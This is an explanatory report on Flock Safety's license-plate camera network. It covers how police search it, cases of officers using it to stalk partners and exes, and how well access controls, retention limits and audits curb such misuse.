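# Flock Safety's audit logs and access controls, and why they did not stop officers from stalking people

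## Flock's camera network and how an officer searches it

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that leases roadside cameras to police departments, local governments, homeowners' associations and businesses. Its main product is an automated license-plate reader (ALPR), a camera that records the plate of each passing vehicle along with the time and place. Police officers can search these records without a warrant to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Flock runs the largest such network in the United States.

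Garrett Langley, now Flock's chief executive, started the company in 2017 to protect his Atlanta neighborhood from a string of smash-and-grab thefts. The first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking*. Homeowners' associations were the first customers, and police departments followed. Plate readers had existed since 1976, and many patrol cars already carried one. Flock offered fixed cameras at around $3,000 each per year, cheap enough for a small-town force, and let each force share its cameras with officers elsewhere.

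### What a camera stores

A reading consists of a picture of the plate, a wider picture of the vehicle, and the location, date and time. Flock's software adds a description of the vehicle, which the company calls Vehicle Fingerprint. Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025) defines it as attributes such as type, make, color, state of registration, missing or covered plates, bumper stickers, decals, roof racks and bike racks. An officer who never saw the plate can therefore search for a white minivan with bumper stickers, for example.

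The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* explains that the cameras record a car only at single points, and do not follow it between them as a GPS tracker would. How much these gaps protect anyone depends on where the cameras are, because most people drive the same few roads. One woman lives in Jefferson, Georgia, and her former boyfriend, a police chief, was facing charges of stalking her with plate readers when he died. One Flock camera in Jefferson covered her road to the supermarket, another faced a gas station, and two more covered the small downtown in opposite directions. In a town like that, a few readings are enough to show when someone shops and when she leaves home.

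### A search, step by step

The officer starts by logging in to Flock's website or app. The agency's leaders choose who gets an account, and an administrator grants the accounts, sets the options and can review searches. Under the license agreement, users must sign up with an agency-issued email address and may not share their passwords. Since the beginning of August 2026, Flock has also required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password, as Langley (2026) told customers in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*.

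The officer then enters details of the car. City of Orange's *Flock Training Outline*, written for police in California, teaches officers to type a full plate, or to tick a box if they have only part of one and put a question mark for any character a witness missed. They can also filter by color. By default, Flock shows only matches in which its software has at least 75% confidence, but the officer can lower that threshold to see more. Have I Been Flocked's *Search Types*, a guide on an independent website critical of the company, lists other tools, including one that takes a photograph of a car and finds others that look like it. Another, convoy search, takes a plate and returns the plates that often appear near it, which can belong to an accomplice or to someone who drives the same route to work.

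The officer must also state a purpose. Since December 2025, the first required field has been the offense type, a standard crime category that the officer picks from a menu. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), Flock's announcement of the menu, explains that the older reason field, where officers type their own words, became optional. It is still required if the officer chooses "Other" or the agency mandates it.

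Then the officer chooses which cameras to search. The ordinary search tool covers the agency's own cameras and any that other agencies have shared with it directly. A second tool, Lookup, shows where cameras across the state or country recorded a single plate over the past 1, 7, 14 or 30 days.

The results appear as cards, one for each sighting, and the officer can expand a card to see how many times cameras have caught that plate. The officer can also view the sightings on a map. The trainers in Orange present Lookup as the way to find a vehicle's travel patterns. With Lookup, an officer may see where a car has been without seeing the pictures, unless the agency that owns the camera shares them directly. Even without the pictures, an officer could use the locations to learn where a former partner spends her evenings.

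In this standard sequence, no second person has to approve the search. The officer decides whom to look for and gives the reason, and the results come back before anyone else has read that reason.

### Hot lists, retention and sharing

A search covers readings that Flock already holds, while a hot list is a list of plates that triggers an alert to officers when a camera later reads one of them. Many entries come from official databases. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network*, a product page, names the FBI, its National Crime Information Center, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and more than 19 state databases. Officers can also make their own lists. *Flock Safety* (2024), a chapter in a dispatch center's manual, describes "custom" hot lists on which an officer or detective places any car of interest.

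Alerts can be wrong. According to the manual, a recovered car can still show up as stolen for up to 24 hours, and cameras sometimes misread plates, so dispatchers must check every hit. Langley puts reported errors at fewer than nine per million alerts, a figure that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. Alerts that work as designed can also be misused, because once an officer has put a plate on a custom list, the system reports each new sighting without the officer having to search again.

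How far back an officer can search depends on how long Flock keeps plate readings before deleting them. The default was 30 days from the company's founding until August 2026, when Flock lowered it to seven days, but existing customers keep the period they had. Under a contract signed by the City of Monroe, Washington, for example, Flock deletes footage on a rolling 30-day basis, and the city must download anything it wants to keep longer. State rules vary widely. New Hampshire requires deletion within minutes. On September 30, 2026, Missouri's governor ordered police to delete within 30 days any record not tied to an active investigation (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

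A short retention period protects a driver whom nobody was looking for last month much more than it protects someone an officer is already watching. An officer who looks up the same plate once a week will see every sighting, even if Flock deletes the readings after seven days.

How widely an officer can search depends on which agencies share their cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), an agency can share its cameras with one other agency, all agencies within a given distance, all agencies in its state, or none. It can also join National Lookup, a pool of agencies that let one another's officers search for a plate across the country. National Lookup accepts only a complete plate number, which prevents an officer from searching the country for every red pickup. This requirement does not stop an officer who already knows the plate number, as a husband or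 former boyfriend usually does. Flock has disabled National Lookup in states such as California that forbid sharing across state lines.

Some police searches run through more than 7,000 camera networks at once, according to Texas Department of Public Safety records cited in KPRC's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026). Not every agency in the pool deliberately chose to join. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that some platforms share data broadly by default, and he mentioned a police chief who said he had not known that his department had opted into nationwide lookup.

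### The size of the network

In August 2026 Flock told The Washington Post that it had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month. That is roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day. The company does not publish the cameras' locations, so outsiders can check the total only by mapping them. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that volunteers at DeFlock, a group opposed to plate readers, had mapped 133,607 readers of all makes by August 20, 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's. The map is probably incomplete, so Flock's figure looks about right.

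Customer counts are harder to compare because the sources count different things. The 6,000 communities are places with cameras. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026), published in May, reports more than 6,000 agencies and more than 140,000 monthly active users. In August, Security Management counted 7,000 police agencies as customers, out of more than 17,000 in the country. The user figure matters most here because each user can run searches. Some customers have since left or are leaving. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026), written by staff at two privacy and digital-rights groups, reports that more than 130 cities had ended their contracts by late September.

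### Who decides what

Flock builds the cameras and software and manages the database. The police agency owns the data under its contract with Flock. The agency decides which officers may search the data, how long to keep it within the limits of state law, and whom to share it with. It is also responsible for what its users do. Langley defended this split to Forbes in 2025, saying, "I don't think it's our job to police the police."

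The contracts limit the purposes for which officers may search. The Monroe agreement allows use only for preventing and prosecuting crime, "bona fide investigations" and gathering evidence. Flock may suspend a customer or user who violates these limits. On August 21, 2026, it added terms that expressly ban using its services to harass or stalk and allow it to suspend access on reasonable suspicion. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, announced the terms in *Building on Trust* and noted that they do not change separately negotiated contracts.

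Owning the data may also give customers less control than it seems to. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined Flock's standard terms from February 2026 and found that customers kept formal ownership while Flock took the exclusive right to control the method, timing and format of access. Flock can change how every agency searches when it wants to, as it did with the offense-type menu.

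Each agency writes its own rules within these limits, because no federal law governs plate readers and state laws vary. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, must document each search with a case, warrant or dispatch number or another unique identifier, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. The dispatch manual forbids any use out of personal interest or curiosity. An officer can break a rule like that and still pass every login check. Misuse here means a search made by someone with a valid account for a purpose outside police work.

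Several safeguards are supposed to prevent misuse or expose it. Access rules determine who gets an account and whose cameras that account can search. Officers must give a reason for each search, and some agencies also require a case code, a number linking the search to a record in the agency's own case system. Flock keeps an audit log of who searched what, when and for what stated reason. An agency can see its own users' searches in the organization audit and other agencies' searches of its cameras in the network audit. Supervisors can read these logs and question the officer. Audit Assistance, a Flock tool launched in April 2026, flags unusual search patterns for the administrator. A newer measure, proactive lockout, automatically suspends a flagged user's access until the administrator has reviewed the activity.

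On August 2, 2026, The Washington Post reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes, 46 of them with Flock's system. Eleven days later, The Verge ran an article headlined "Flock CEO: 'We got this one wrong'". Greenhalgh (2026), in the blog post *Flock CEO*, took this as a grudging apology. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better...*, reported for the Associated Press that Langley announced the same day that several optional safeguards would become mandatory by January 1, 2027.

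## How officers misused the searches and how they were found out

### Kinds of misuse

Published totals of Flock misuse often combine cases that differ greatly in harm. An officer who looks up a former girlfriend every night and one who looks up his own car out of curiosity can be counted together, because both searched for a purpose outside police work.

The largest public collection of cases is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The institute is a civil-liberties law firm that represents residents of San Jose and Norfolk in lawsuits over those cities' plate readers. It classifies a case as "stalking" when an officer used a plate reader to track a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative, whether or not the officer was criminally charged. Another category, "non-law-enforcement use," covers other personal searches and cases in which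 the police have not said what the officer was doing.

Some of these officers seem to have been curious about people they knew, though this is partly a guess because agencies often give no motive. A lieutenant in Colleton County, South Carolina, lost his job for allegedly searching 2,700 times for himself, fellow deputies and other acquaintances. In Springville, Alabama, an officer resigned after an audit found a search for a relative's car.

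Searches for an officer's own car have no obvious victim, and some departments have punished them lightly. Police in Palos Park, Illinois, withdrew an officer's access to Flock over alleged searches for his personal vehicles. The sheriff's office in Tift County, Georgia, demoted a deputy who had searched for himself. But Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three officers accused of looking up themselves, friends or relatives.

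Other officers ran searches as a favor. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy made 10 searches for a co-worker who had no access to Flock, and later resigned. Police in Dunwoody, Georgia, fired an officer who had allegedly looked up a man at the request of a colleague involved with him. The alleged reason for the search was concern about the colleague's safety. San Jose police fired an officer accused of tracking a domestic-violence victim for her abuser, and police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car for a drug suspect. Such favors are hard to trace because the log doesn't identify the person who asked for the search, only the account that ran it.

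A few cases look like retaliation. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, ran more than 100 searches for the car of a man who had filed a complaint against one of them.

### Marci Bakely and the Braselton police chief

Marci Bakely, a single mother and Air Force veteran, is the woman in Jefferson, Georgia, whose former boyfriend followed her through a handful of cameras. She met Michael Steffman on Tinder in 2022, when he was an officer in Braselton, 15 miles from her home. The Washington Post interviewed Bakely and reviewed her messages with Steffman. She told the newspaper that he became controlling after a few months. He went through 13 years of her Facebook history and demanded access to her doorbell camera.

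They broke up in late 2023, but he kept texting. He would message her about a trip to the grocery store, a date or a doctor's appointment, sometimes within minutes. In 2024, when he wrongly suspected she had gone to see a man, he wrote, "I didn't think you would slip up."

Bakely assumed he was watching her house or had hidden a tracker. She put up three cameras at home, ran a hidden-camera detector along the walls, and had a mechanic check her car three times. None of this could have helped, because the cameras recording her car were on poles beside public roads.

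In July 2024 she pressed him for an explanation, and he told her he had used a "Flock camera," which she had never heard of. He said it was a system that reads license plates. He called the search a lapse in judgment and promised never to look again, and she believed he had done it only once.

Months later she heard about Have I Been Flocked on the local news and entered her plate. The site's logs show that Steffman searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. He searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times a week and often between midnight and 4 a.m. Those searches stopped in August 2025. If the 13 months ended then, he made nearly all of them after promising to stop.

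Over the same period, Steffman rose to interim chief of his department in 2024 and chief in April 2025, according to the North Gwinnett Voice's *Braselton police chief resigns, later arrested after earlier protective order attempt*. Bakely did not feel safe complaining to the agency he led.

On August 22, 2025, she instead asked a court for an order keeping him 1,000 yards away for 12 months (WSB-TV, 2025). She wrote that he had used Flock cameras to track her, called her from several phone numbers, tracked her to an arena, and followed her to a neighborhood and then sent her a map of it. The judge refused the same day. He called the past conduct concerning but found "no credible evidence that the petitioner could present on this day" of current stalking. Flock's logs held that kind of evidence, but Bakely had no way to get current records from them.

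The judge advised her to go to the Jackson County sheriff, which led to the arrest. The sheriff's office asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation to investigate, according to the bureau's *GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking* (2025). Flock spokesman Josh Thomas told WSB-TV that the company handed over the search log after the bureau contacted it about a tip. The case began with a complaint, and the log then helped investigators build it.

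On November 14 the town's Facebook page showed Steffman with the mayor and council, celebrating 20 years of service. He resigned on November 19, and the bureau arrested him the same day. He faced a felony charge of violating his oath of office and charges of stalking, harassing communications and misuse of plate readers. He paid a $13,000 bond and left jail within an hour.

The former Braselton police chief died before any court tested the charges against him. State agents investigated a death at his home on April 24, 2026, and later confirmed that he was dead, according to WGTJ's *Former Braselton police chief found dead at his home* (2026). The Post reported that officials called his death a suicide. The bureau's findings therefore remain accusations, although the texts and search logs are on record.

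A second Braselton officer also came under suspicion. The town dismissed him in September 2026 after an internal investigation, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Braselton officer ousted after internal audit uncovers Flock camera misuse* (2026). He had allegedly tracked people he knew personally in 2024 and 2025, and Steffman ran the department for much of that period. The town council did not approve a permanent successor to Steffman, Michael G. Wilkie, until November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia town gets new police chief after former resigned over Flock misconduct* (2026).

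Published counts of Steffman's searches differ, mainly because they cover different plates and dates. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, published on Have I Been Flocked after the arrest, van Pelt counted 411 searches for one plate between October 2024 and August 2025. The Post's figure of about 600 covers two plates and seems to start a few months earlier. Van Pelt warned that redactions in the logs may distort the numbers, so both counts may be inexact.

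A third set of records suggests that Steffman was still searching after Bakely went to court, though perhaps for someone else. Lookout (2025), a news site in Santa Cruz, California, reported on logs that a local group opposed to the cameras had obtained from Braselton. He kept searching for the three plates he looked up most until September 2025. The group then found the plate he looked up most in the logs of Capitola, California, whose data he had searched three times in early 2025. Capitola's police chief said she had not known about those searches.

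### Other cases and how they ended

In Orange City, Florida, officer Jarmarus Brown searched for a girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* takes these figures from court records. A colleague noticed a picture of the woman's car on Brown's screen and told him to stop because he could get into trouble. Brown replied that he knew and would stop.

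Brown called the woman on FaceTime to show her videos of her own driving, according to a sheriff's report that the Post reviewed. An investigator also alleged that he once grabbed her in her apartment and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly replied, "The police are already here." Brown pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. In the summer of 2026, a judge sentenced him to five years of probation and a $618 fine.

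Alexander Vanny, a former deputy in Riverside County, California, received the heaviest sentence among the cases in the Post's investigation. A jury convicted him on 10 charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. His attorney maintains that he acted out of concern for his former fiancée. Prosecutors also accused Vanny of following her around town and hiding a camera in her roommate's bathroom, so his sentence is weak evidence of how courts treat Flock searches alone. The reports on his case do not give the number of searches he ran.

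A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted officer Zachary Klein on 100 felony counts in August 2026. According to the Institute for Justice, he is accused of running more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances. The department responded by turning off all of its Flock cameras. No plea or verdict has been reported so far.

Police in Shively, Kentucky, accuse officer Asad Zahir of searching for his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* places the searches in the first several months of 2026, which works out to several a day. She is the mother of his child. Unlike Bakely, who was refused an order of protection, she had already obtained one against Zahir, but he could still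 log in and search. He is suspended and faces several criminal charges.

George Oppedyk, the former sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's car hundreds of times but faced no charges. His successor told the Post that Oppedyk kept searching several times a day for weeks after a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general. Oppedyk said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime and said Idaho has no separate offense for misusing a plate reader. Oppedyk left office in April 2026, more than two years early.

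At least eight states treat such misuse as a crime, according to the Post. Georgia, one of the eight, classifies it as a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature." An officer can therefore be arrested in Georgia for a search that could lead to nothing worse than early retirement in Idaho.

### How many officers

The best-known total is still the Post's count of at least 50 officers, including 46 in cases involving Flock searches. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. Local news outlets had already covered many of the cases, and the Institute for Justice had compiled some of them.

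In 26 of the 50 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In other cases the authorities had not said who the targets were, so more than 26 officers may well have stalked someone.

The Washington Post was still using the figure "at least 50" in early October, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026), a summary on Newsroom America. The figure was out of date by then. In September alone, Indiana prosecutors charged a sheriff's deputy with more than 400 felonies over an alleged 6,000 searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others, and several Indianapolis officers also faced charges.

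The Institute for Justice has kept adding to its list of romantic stalking cases, which had 90 entries by November 2026. A handful involve another make of camera or an unspecified one. In one of the latest cases, investigators found that a former deputy in Indian River County, Florida, who was already under arrest for stalking, had looked up several women on Flock. The institute leaves out cases with no clear romantic link, and it considers the list an undercount because some misuse goes undetected and some departments probably settle cases quietly.

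The Institute for Justice's broader database held 197 incidents in early September 2026 and 279 in a later version that autumn, but both totals overstate the number of officers caught misusing Flock. Of the 197, roughly 145 involve stalking and other personal or unexplained searches. About 20 are other kinds of misuse, such as sharing data in violation of state law. Around 30 are errors in which a camera misread a plate or police misunderstood the data, and some of those ended with officers holding innocent drivers at gunpoint.

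For Georgia alone, WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) counted at least 40 officers arrested or under investigation as of November 16. The two newest were former officers in Norcross and Forest Park. The station counts only officers it has reported on. The institute's database already had more than 60 Georgia entries in early September, because it also draws on other outlets and public records. Georgia's total is unusually high, but the state has a specific law against misuse, and many of its agencies audited their searches in the summer of 2026.

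### How the searches came to light

For most of the period since 2022, victims did more than police departments to expose this misuse. The Institute for Justice found that most of the romantic stalking cases began when a victim went to the police, usually with a broader complaint about stalking, and only a few began with an internal investigation.

Victims often knew about the searches because of what the officer said to them. Steffman told Bakely what he was using. In Kechi, Kansas, police lieutenant Victor Heiar described to his ex-wife the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday and the day care center she had hidden from him. He later pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, and received 18 months of probation. These men wanted the women to know they were being watched. If an officer looks up a plate and never mentions it, the driver has nothing to report.

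Complaints do not always stop an officer. Alexandria Griffith, in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, says the police and the district attorney's office dismissed her repeated warnings about her husband, an officer who had sent her a screenshot from a Flock competitor's license plate reader. Within days, according to a police report, he confronted her with a gun at her parents' home. He disputes that account, but he pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

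People also discovered misuse through public search logs. In Milwaukee, a woman and her former partner looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked and found that officer Josue Ayala had searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. Reporters have used such logs to find plates that one officer searched repeatedly, then asked the department for an explanation. Cases surfaced this way in at least three Florida counties. A Post reporter also found unusual patterns that led to an investigation in Georgetown, Indiana, where police arrested an officer accused of looking up his wife and a man she knew.

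During 2026, police departments began to find more cases themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026) describes a wave of audits in Georgia. DeKalb County suspended eight police employees after an audit. Savannah fired six after Flock's audit software flagged possible misuse, and four of them had been arrested by August 22, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026). In July, the same software led to five firings in Albany, Georgia.

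The table gives examples of each route. Most of the search counts are totals that investigators, reporters or websites calculated from the logs, so they show roughly how many searches an officer had run by the time the case became public, but not which search led to his discovery.

| How it came to light | Case | Known searches | Outcome so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's complaint | Braselton, Georgia: police chief | About 600 | Charged; died before trial | The Washington Post |
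| Victims using an outside website | Milwaukee: officer | Nearly 180 in two months | Charged; resigned | Institute for Justice |
| Colleagues' report | Chesterfield County, Virginia: intelligence investigator | Not published | Arrested and charged | Institute for Justice |
| Reporter's inquiry | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana: deputy | Thousands over several years | Fired | Institute for Justice |
| Reporters studying search logs | Pinellas County, Florida: deputy | 300 | Arrested | Institute for Justice |
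| Agency audit | Little Rock, Arkansas: officer | 28 in 10 days | Fired | Institute for Justice |
| Agency audit | Niceville, Florida: officer | 192 | Pleaded no contest; probation | The Washington Post |
| Flock's audit software | Savannah, Georgia: two officers | About 400 each | Fired and charged | Institute for Justice |

The Little Rock case suggests that a timely audit can catch misuse early, since the officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates over only 10 days. But the evidence is too thin to conclude that audits catch officers earlier than reporters do. The two Savannah officers had allegedly made hundreds of searches before the software flagged anything, and Flock had launched the tool only that April. Reporters also look for the most extreme patterns, so their cases will tend to have high search counts.

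An audit also does not settle how common misuse is. Coty Hall, the officer in Niceville, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" in his department used the system improperly and that supervisors did not audit it enough. His chief replied that the department had audited its Flock use and found only one person out of compliance. Both had an obvious interest in what they said, because Hall's account spreads the blame across the department and the chief's limits it to one person.

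Milwaukee's police department assigned detective Tehrangi Chapman to look into Ayala's searches. Prosecutors later charged Chapman with misconduct too, alleging that he had used Flock to follow two people over the course of a year.

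## Access controls: who can search, and which data

Most of the officers accused of misusing Flock had permission to log in. An agency gives officers accounts for police work, and they may look up a particular car only if they have a police reason. Access controls can keep out people without accounts, but they do little to stop an authorized user from searching for personal reasons, because an officer following his wife enters a plate the same way as a detective following a suspect.

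### Who gets an account

Some agencies are stricter than others about who gets an account. The City of Bloomington, Indiana, says its police give access only to sworn officers and data analysts, who must complete training and use their own log-ins. Elsewhere, dispatchers and other civilian staff can search too. A dispatcher supervisor in Conyers, Georgia, allegedly used her access more than 30 times between April and July 2026 for purposes outside police work, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Conyers Police Department Employee for Misuse* (2026).

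Some people get access through a second agency. An officer in Polk County, Georgia, could search the Cedartown police department's system because she belonged to a regional drug task force. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former Polk County Police Officer for Misuse* (2026) reports that state agents charged her with four counts of misusing the system. An agency that counts only its own staff can underestimate how many people search its cameras.

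Account rules are least effective against the people who set them. Steffman ran the Braselton department for much of the time he was looking up Bakely's car. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned amid allegations that he had used Flock to monitor his former wife while she was seeking court protection from him. The Institute for Justice says he was also accused of telling other officers to track her.

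### What multi-factor login prevents

In August 2026, Flock made a second login step mandatory, such as entering a code sent to a phone. This step protects against people who have somebody else's password. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for leaving it optional (Wyden, 2025). Congressional staff had found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts in a public tool that tracks logins taken by malware. A security researcher had also given them a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where Flock accounts appeared to be for sale.

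With a second factor, a thief needs more than a password to log in. Thieves can still intercept codes sent by text message or trick users into handing them over. The two lawmakers criticized Flock for not requiring a method that resists such tricks. In his August announcement, Langley did not specify which methods Flock would accept.

The new requirement probably changed little for most agencies. Around the time of the letter, Flock said that 97% of its police customers had already turned the feature on, according to Lukens's *Flock Camera System Breach*.

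Multi-factor login also makes it harder to share an account. Wyden described a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, on a Drug Enforcement Administration task force who confirmed that its members commonly used his login to search Flock. With a second factor, the detective would have had to approve each login from a new computer. That would stop people from using his account without his knowledge, but a detective willing to share his password could also approve the login.

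Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who had allegedly used a colleague's credentials to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. If the colleague did not know, two-factor authentication could have locked the officer out. But that case is unusual, and two-factor authentication does not stop an officer who logs in to his own account, because he has the phone needed to pass the second check.

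A login check can't stop an officer who has access from running searches for a colleague who doesn't. In Hall County, Georgia, Taylor McArthur worked in the jail and had no access to Flock. She asked Jason Orellana, a patrol deputy who did, to look up people she knew, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*. Orellana ran 10 searches for her with his own login. Both resigned while under investigation. To prevent such favors, an agency has to reduce the number of people with access or have somebody check each search before it runs.

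### Cutting the number of users

Hall County restricted who can search. Sheriff Gerald Couch announced in September 2026 that he had cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24, all of whom must complete special training, according to WSB-TV's *Deputy suspected of misusing Flock resigns, 7th departure from same sheriff's office*. A jail deputy now has far fewer colleagues who could run a search as a favor.

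Milwaukee has gone further by cutting off most of its officers. About 600 had access when prosecutors charged Josue Ayala with misconduct, according to the local television station TMJ4. Ayala, whose nearly 180 searches came to light through Have I Been Flocked, later received a year of probation, as News From The States reports. Two weeks after the charge, only officers in "sensitive positions" in the Criminal Investigation Bureau could still search, and only in emergencies, according to TMJ4's *MPD cuts off most officers' access to license plate reader database*. At one point the department also revoked everyone's access and required officers to get their captain's approval to regain it (FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Flock camera use questions; MPD updates policy*).

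After prosecutors charged a second member of the Milwaukee police, detective Tehrangi Chapman, Mayor Cavalier Johnson insisted on tighter limits. Police agreed to give access only to supervisors, not officers or detectives, according to FOX6 News' *Flock policy, Milwaukee police agree to changes; what we know*. The department also restricted searches to serious crimes such as shootings, rape, robbery and abductions, and stopped sharing its Flock data with other agencies, TMJ4 reported.

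The supervisors-only rule would have prevented both Ayala and Chapman from running searches themselves. They would have had to ask a supervisor, as detectives must now do. That is a check on misuse, though it takes time in an urgent case and depends on the supervisor questioning the request. The rule would not have stopped Steffman or the lieutenant in Colleton County, South Carolina, because both held supervisory ranks.

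An officer who loses access to Flock may still be able to look up the same car if the department has other plate readers that the restrictions don't cover. As of June 2026, Milwaukee police had 35 Flock cameras, 39 Genetec cameras and Axon readers in 80 patrol vehicles. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service found it unclear whether the mayor's new limits covered all three systems.

### Sharing settings and offense filtering

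An agency can also limit which data its own users and other agencies' users can access, mainly through the sharing setting. Flock told Congress in August 2025 that about 75% of its police customers had joined National Lookup. Wyden suspected that so many had joined because Flock required agencies to share their own data before they could search nationally.

California has the tightest limits on sharing across state lines. In an email to police there, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged that some communities had shared data outside the state before the company changed the settings. It turned off National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025. In June it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with California agencies and, with customers' consent, ended any remaining arrangements. These changes should now prevent searches like the one Steffman made from Georgia in early 2025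 of data belonging to Capitola, California.

Cameras near a victim's home are more useful to most stalkers than distant ones. Bakely lived 15 miles from Braselton, so at least some of the cameras that recorded her errands probably belonged to an agency other than Steffman's. If that agency had not shared its data with Braselton, directly or through a wider pool, Steffman would have seen much less. But neighboring departments have good reason to share, because a stolen car often turns up in the next town. A department that wants to protect residents from officers in nearby departments has to give up some of the sharing it probably values most.

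Sharing settings also work only if someone checks them. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's Flock data. The city shut down and covered its cameras, according to the Institute for Justice.

In August 2026 Flock announced offense filtering, which lets an agency that shares its cameras choose which types of offense another agency may search for. Until then, sharing cameras with another agency generally meant allowing every kind of search. Langley gave the example of a city that lets a neighbor look for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent criminals but blocks searches related to immigration enforcement. Businesses and homeowners' associations that share their cameras with police did not have the filter at first. In *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*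 (2026), published on September 1, Flock promised it to them later in the year.

Offense filtering can help a city carry out a policy that other agencies are willing to respect, but it is a poor defense against stalking. The filter applies only to searches by outside agencies, so it does not restrict an officer who searches his own department's cameras. It also relies on the offense type the officer picks, which may be false, as the ACLU (2026) pointed out.

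### Seven-day retention

The seven-day default that Flock introduced in August 2026 applies only to new law enforcement customers. Existing customers keep their current period unless they change it, and any customer can pick a longer one where state law allows. Private customers keep their existing terms.

Flock recommends a seven-day retention period to everyone, while the ACLU recommends 48 hours. Some agencies have shortened their retention periods on their own. Hall County went from 30 days to seven. Police in neighboring Gwinnett County, where prosecutors had charged three officers, chose 15 days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

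A short period limits how far back an officer can see on the first search. Suppose an officer and his partner separate, and he first looks up her car on day 30. He then searches every three days and saves the results. The table compares what he learns under each period.

| | 30-day retention | Seven-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Days he can see in the first search | 1 to 30 | 24 to 30 |
| Days in his saved trail by day 60 | 1 to 60 | 24 to 60 |
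| Longest he can wait between searches without losing any days | 30 days | 7 days |

With seven-day retention, an officer who searches every three days cannot see the first 23 days of sightings. He still gets every sighting from day 24 onward, as he would with the longer retention period, because each search overlaps the last by four days. Some accused officers searched much more often than every three days, including Ayala, who averaged about three searches a day.

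In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, Wheeler uses the same reasoning to argue that deleting data does not prevent abuse. Wheeler is a former police crime analyst who was an expert witness for the Institute for Justice in its case against Norfolk. He also argues that deletion harms investigations, since detectives often need more than 30 days to identify a murder suspect, and that a defendant might need the same records to prove he was elsewhere.

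Investigators found that one Hall County deputy had used Flock only twice for personal reasons, so Wheeler goes a little too far in claiming that every officer who abused the system searched for the same plates over and over. Keeping plate records for a week instead of a month considerably limits what such an officer can find, as it does for a thief who gets into an account once. It also forces a persistent stalker to search more often, which leaves more entries in the audit log for a reviewer to notice.

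Flock says seven days is long enough for most police work. Langley wrote that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week more than 90% of the time. Police run those searches when they are still trying to identify a car. The figure leaves out searches for a known plate, the kind that stalkers usually run.

For longer investigations, Flock introduced Evidence Mode, which lets detectives keep specific readings in separate storage after the normal deletion date. Customers that adopt seven-day retention get it at no extra charge. The ACLU noted that the effect depends on what the feature keeps. If it saves only the readings that police judge to be possible evidence in a particular case, the total amount of stored data should fall. If every search tied to a case number preserves all the data searched, Flock could keep nearly everything indefinitely. Saving only the readings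 that match a search might still let an officer preserve a former partner's movements by attaching the search to an unrelated case.

### Approval by a judge

None of these controls requires anyone outside the agency to approve a search in advance. A warrant requirement would, because an officer would have to explain to a judge, under oath, what crime he was investigating and why the car's movements were likely to provide evidence of it.

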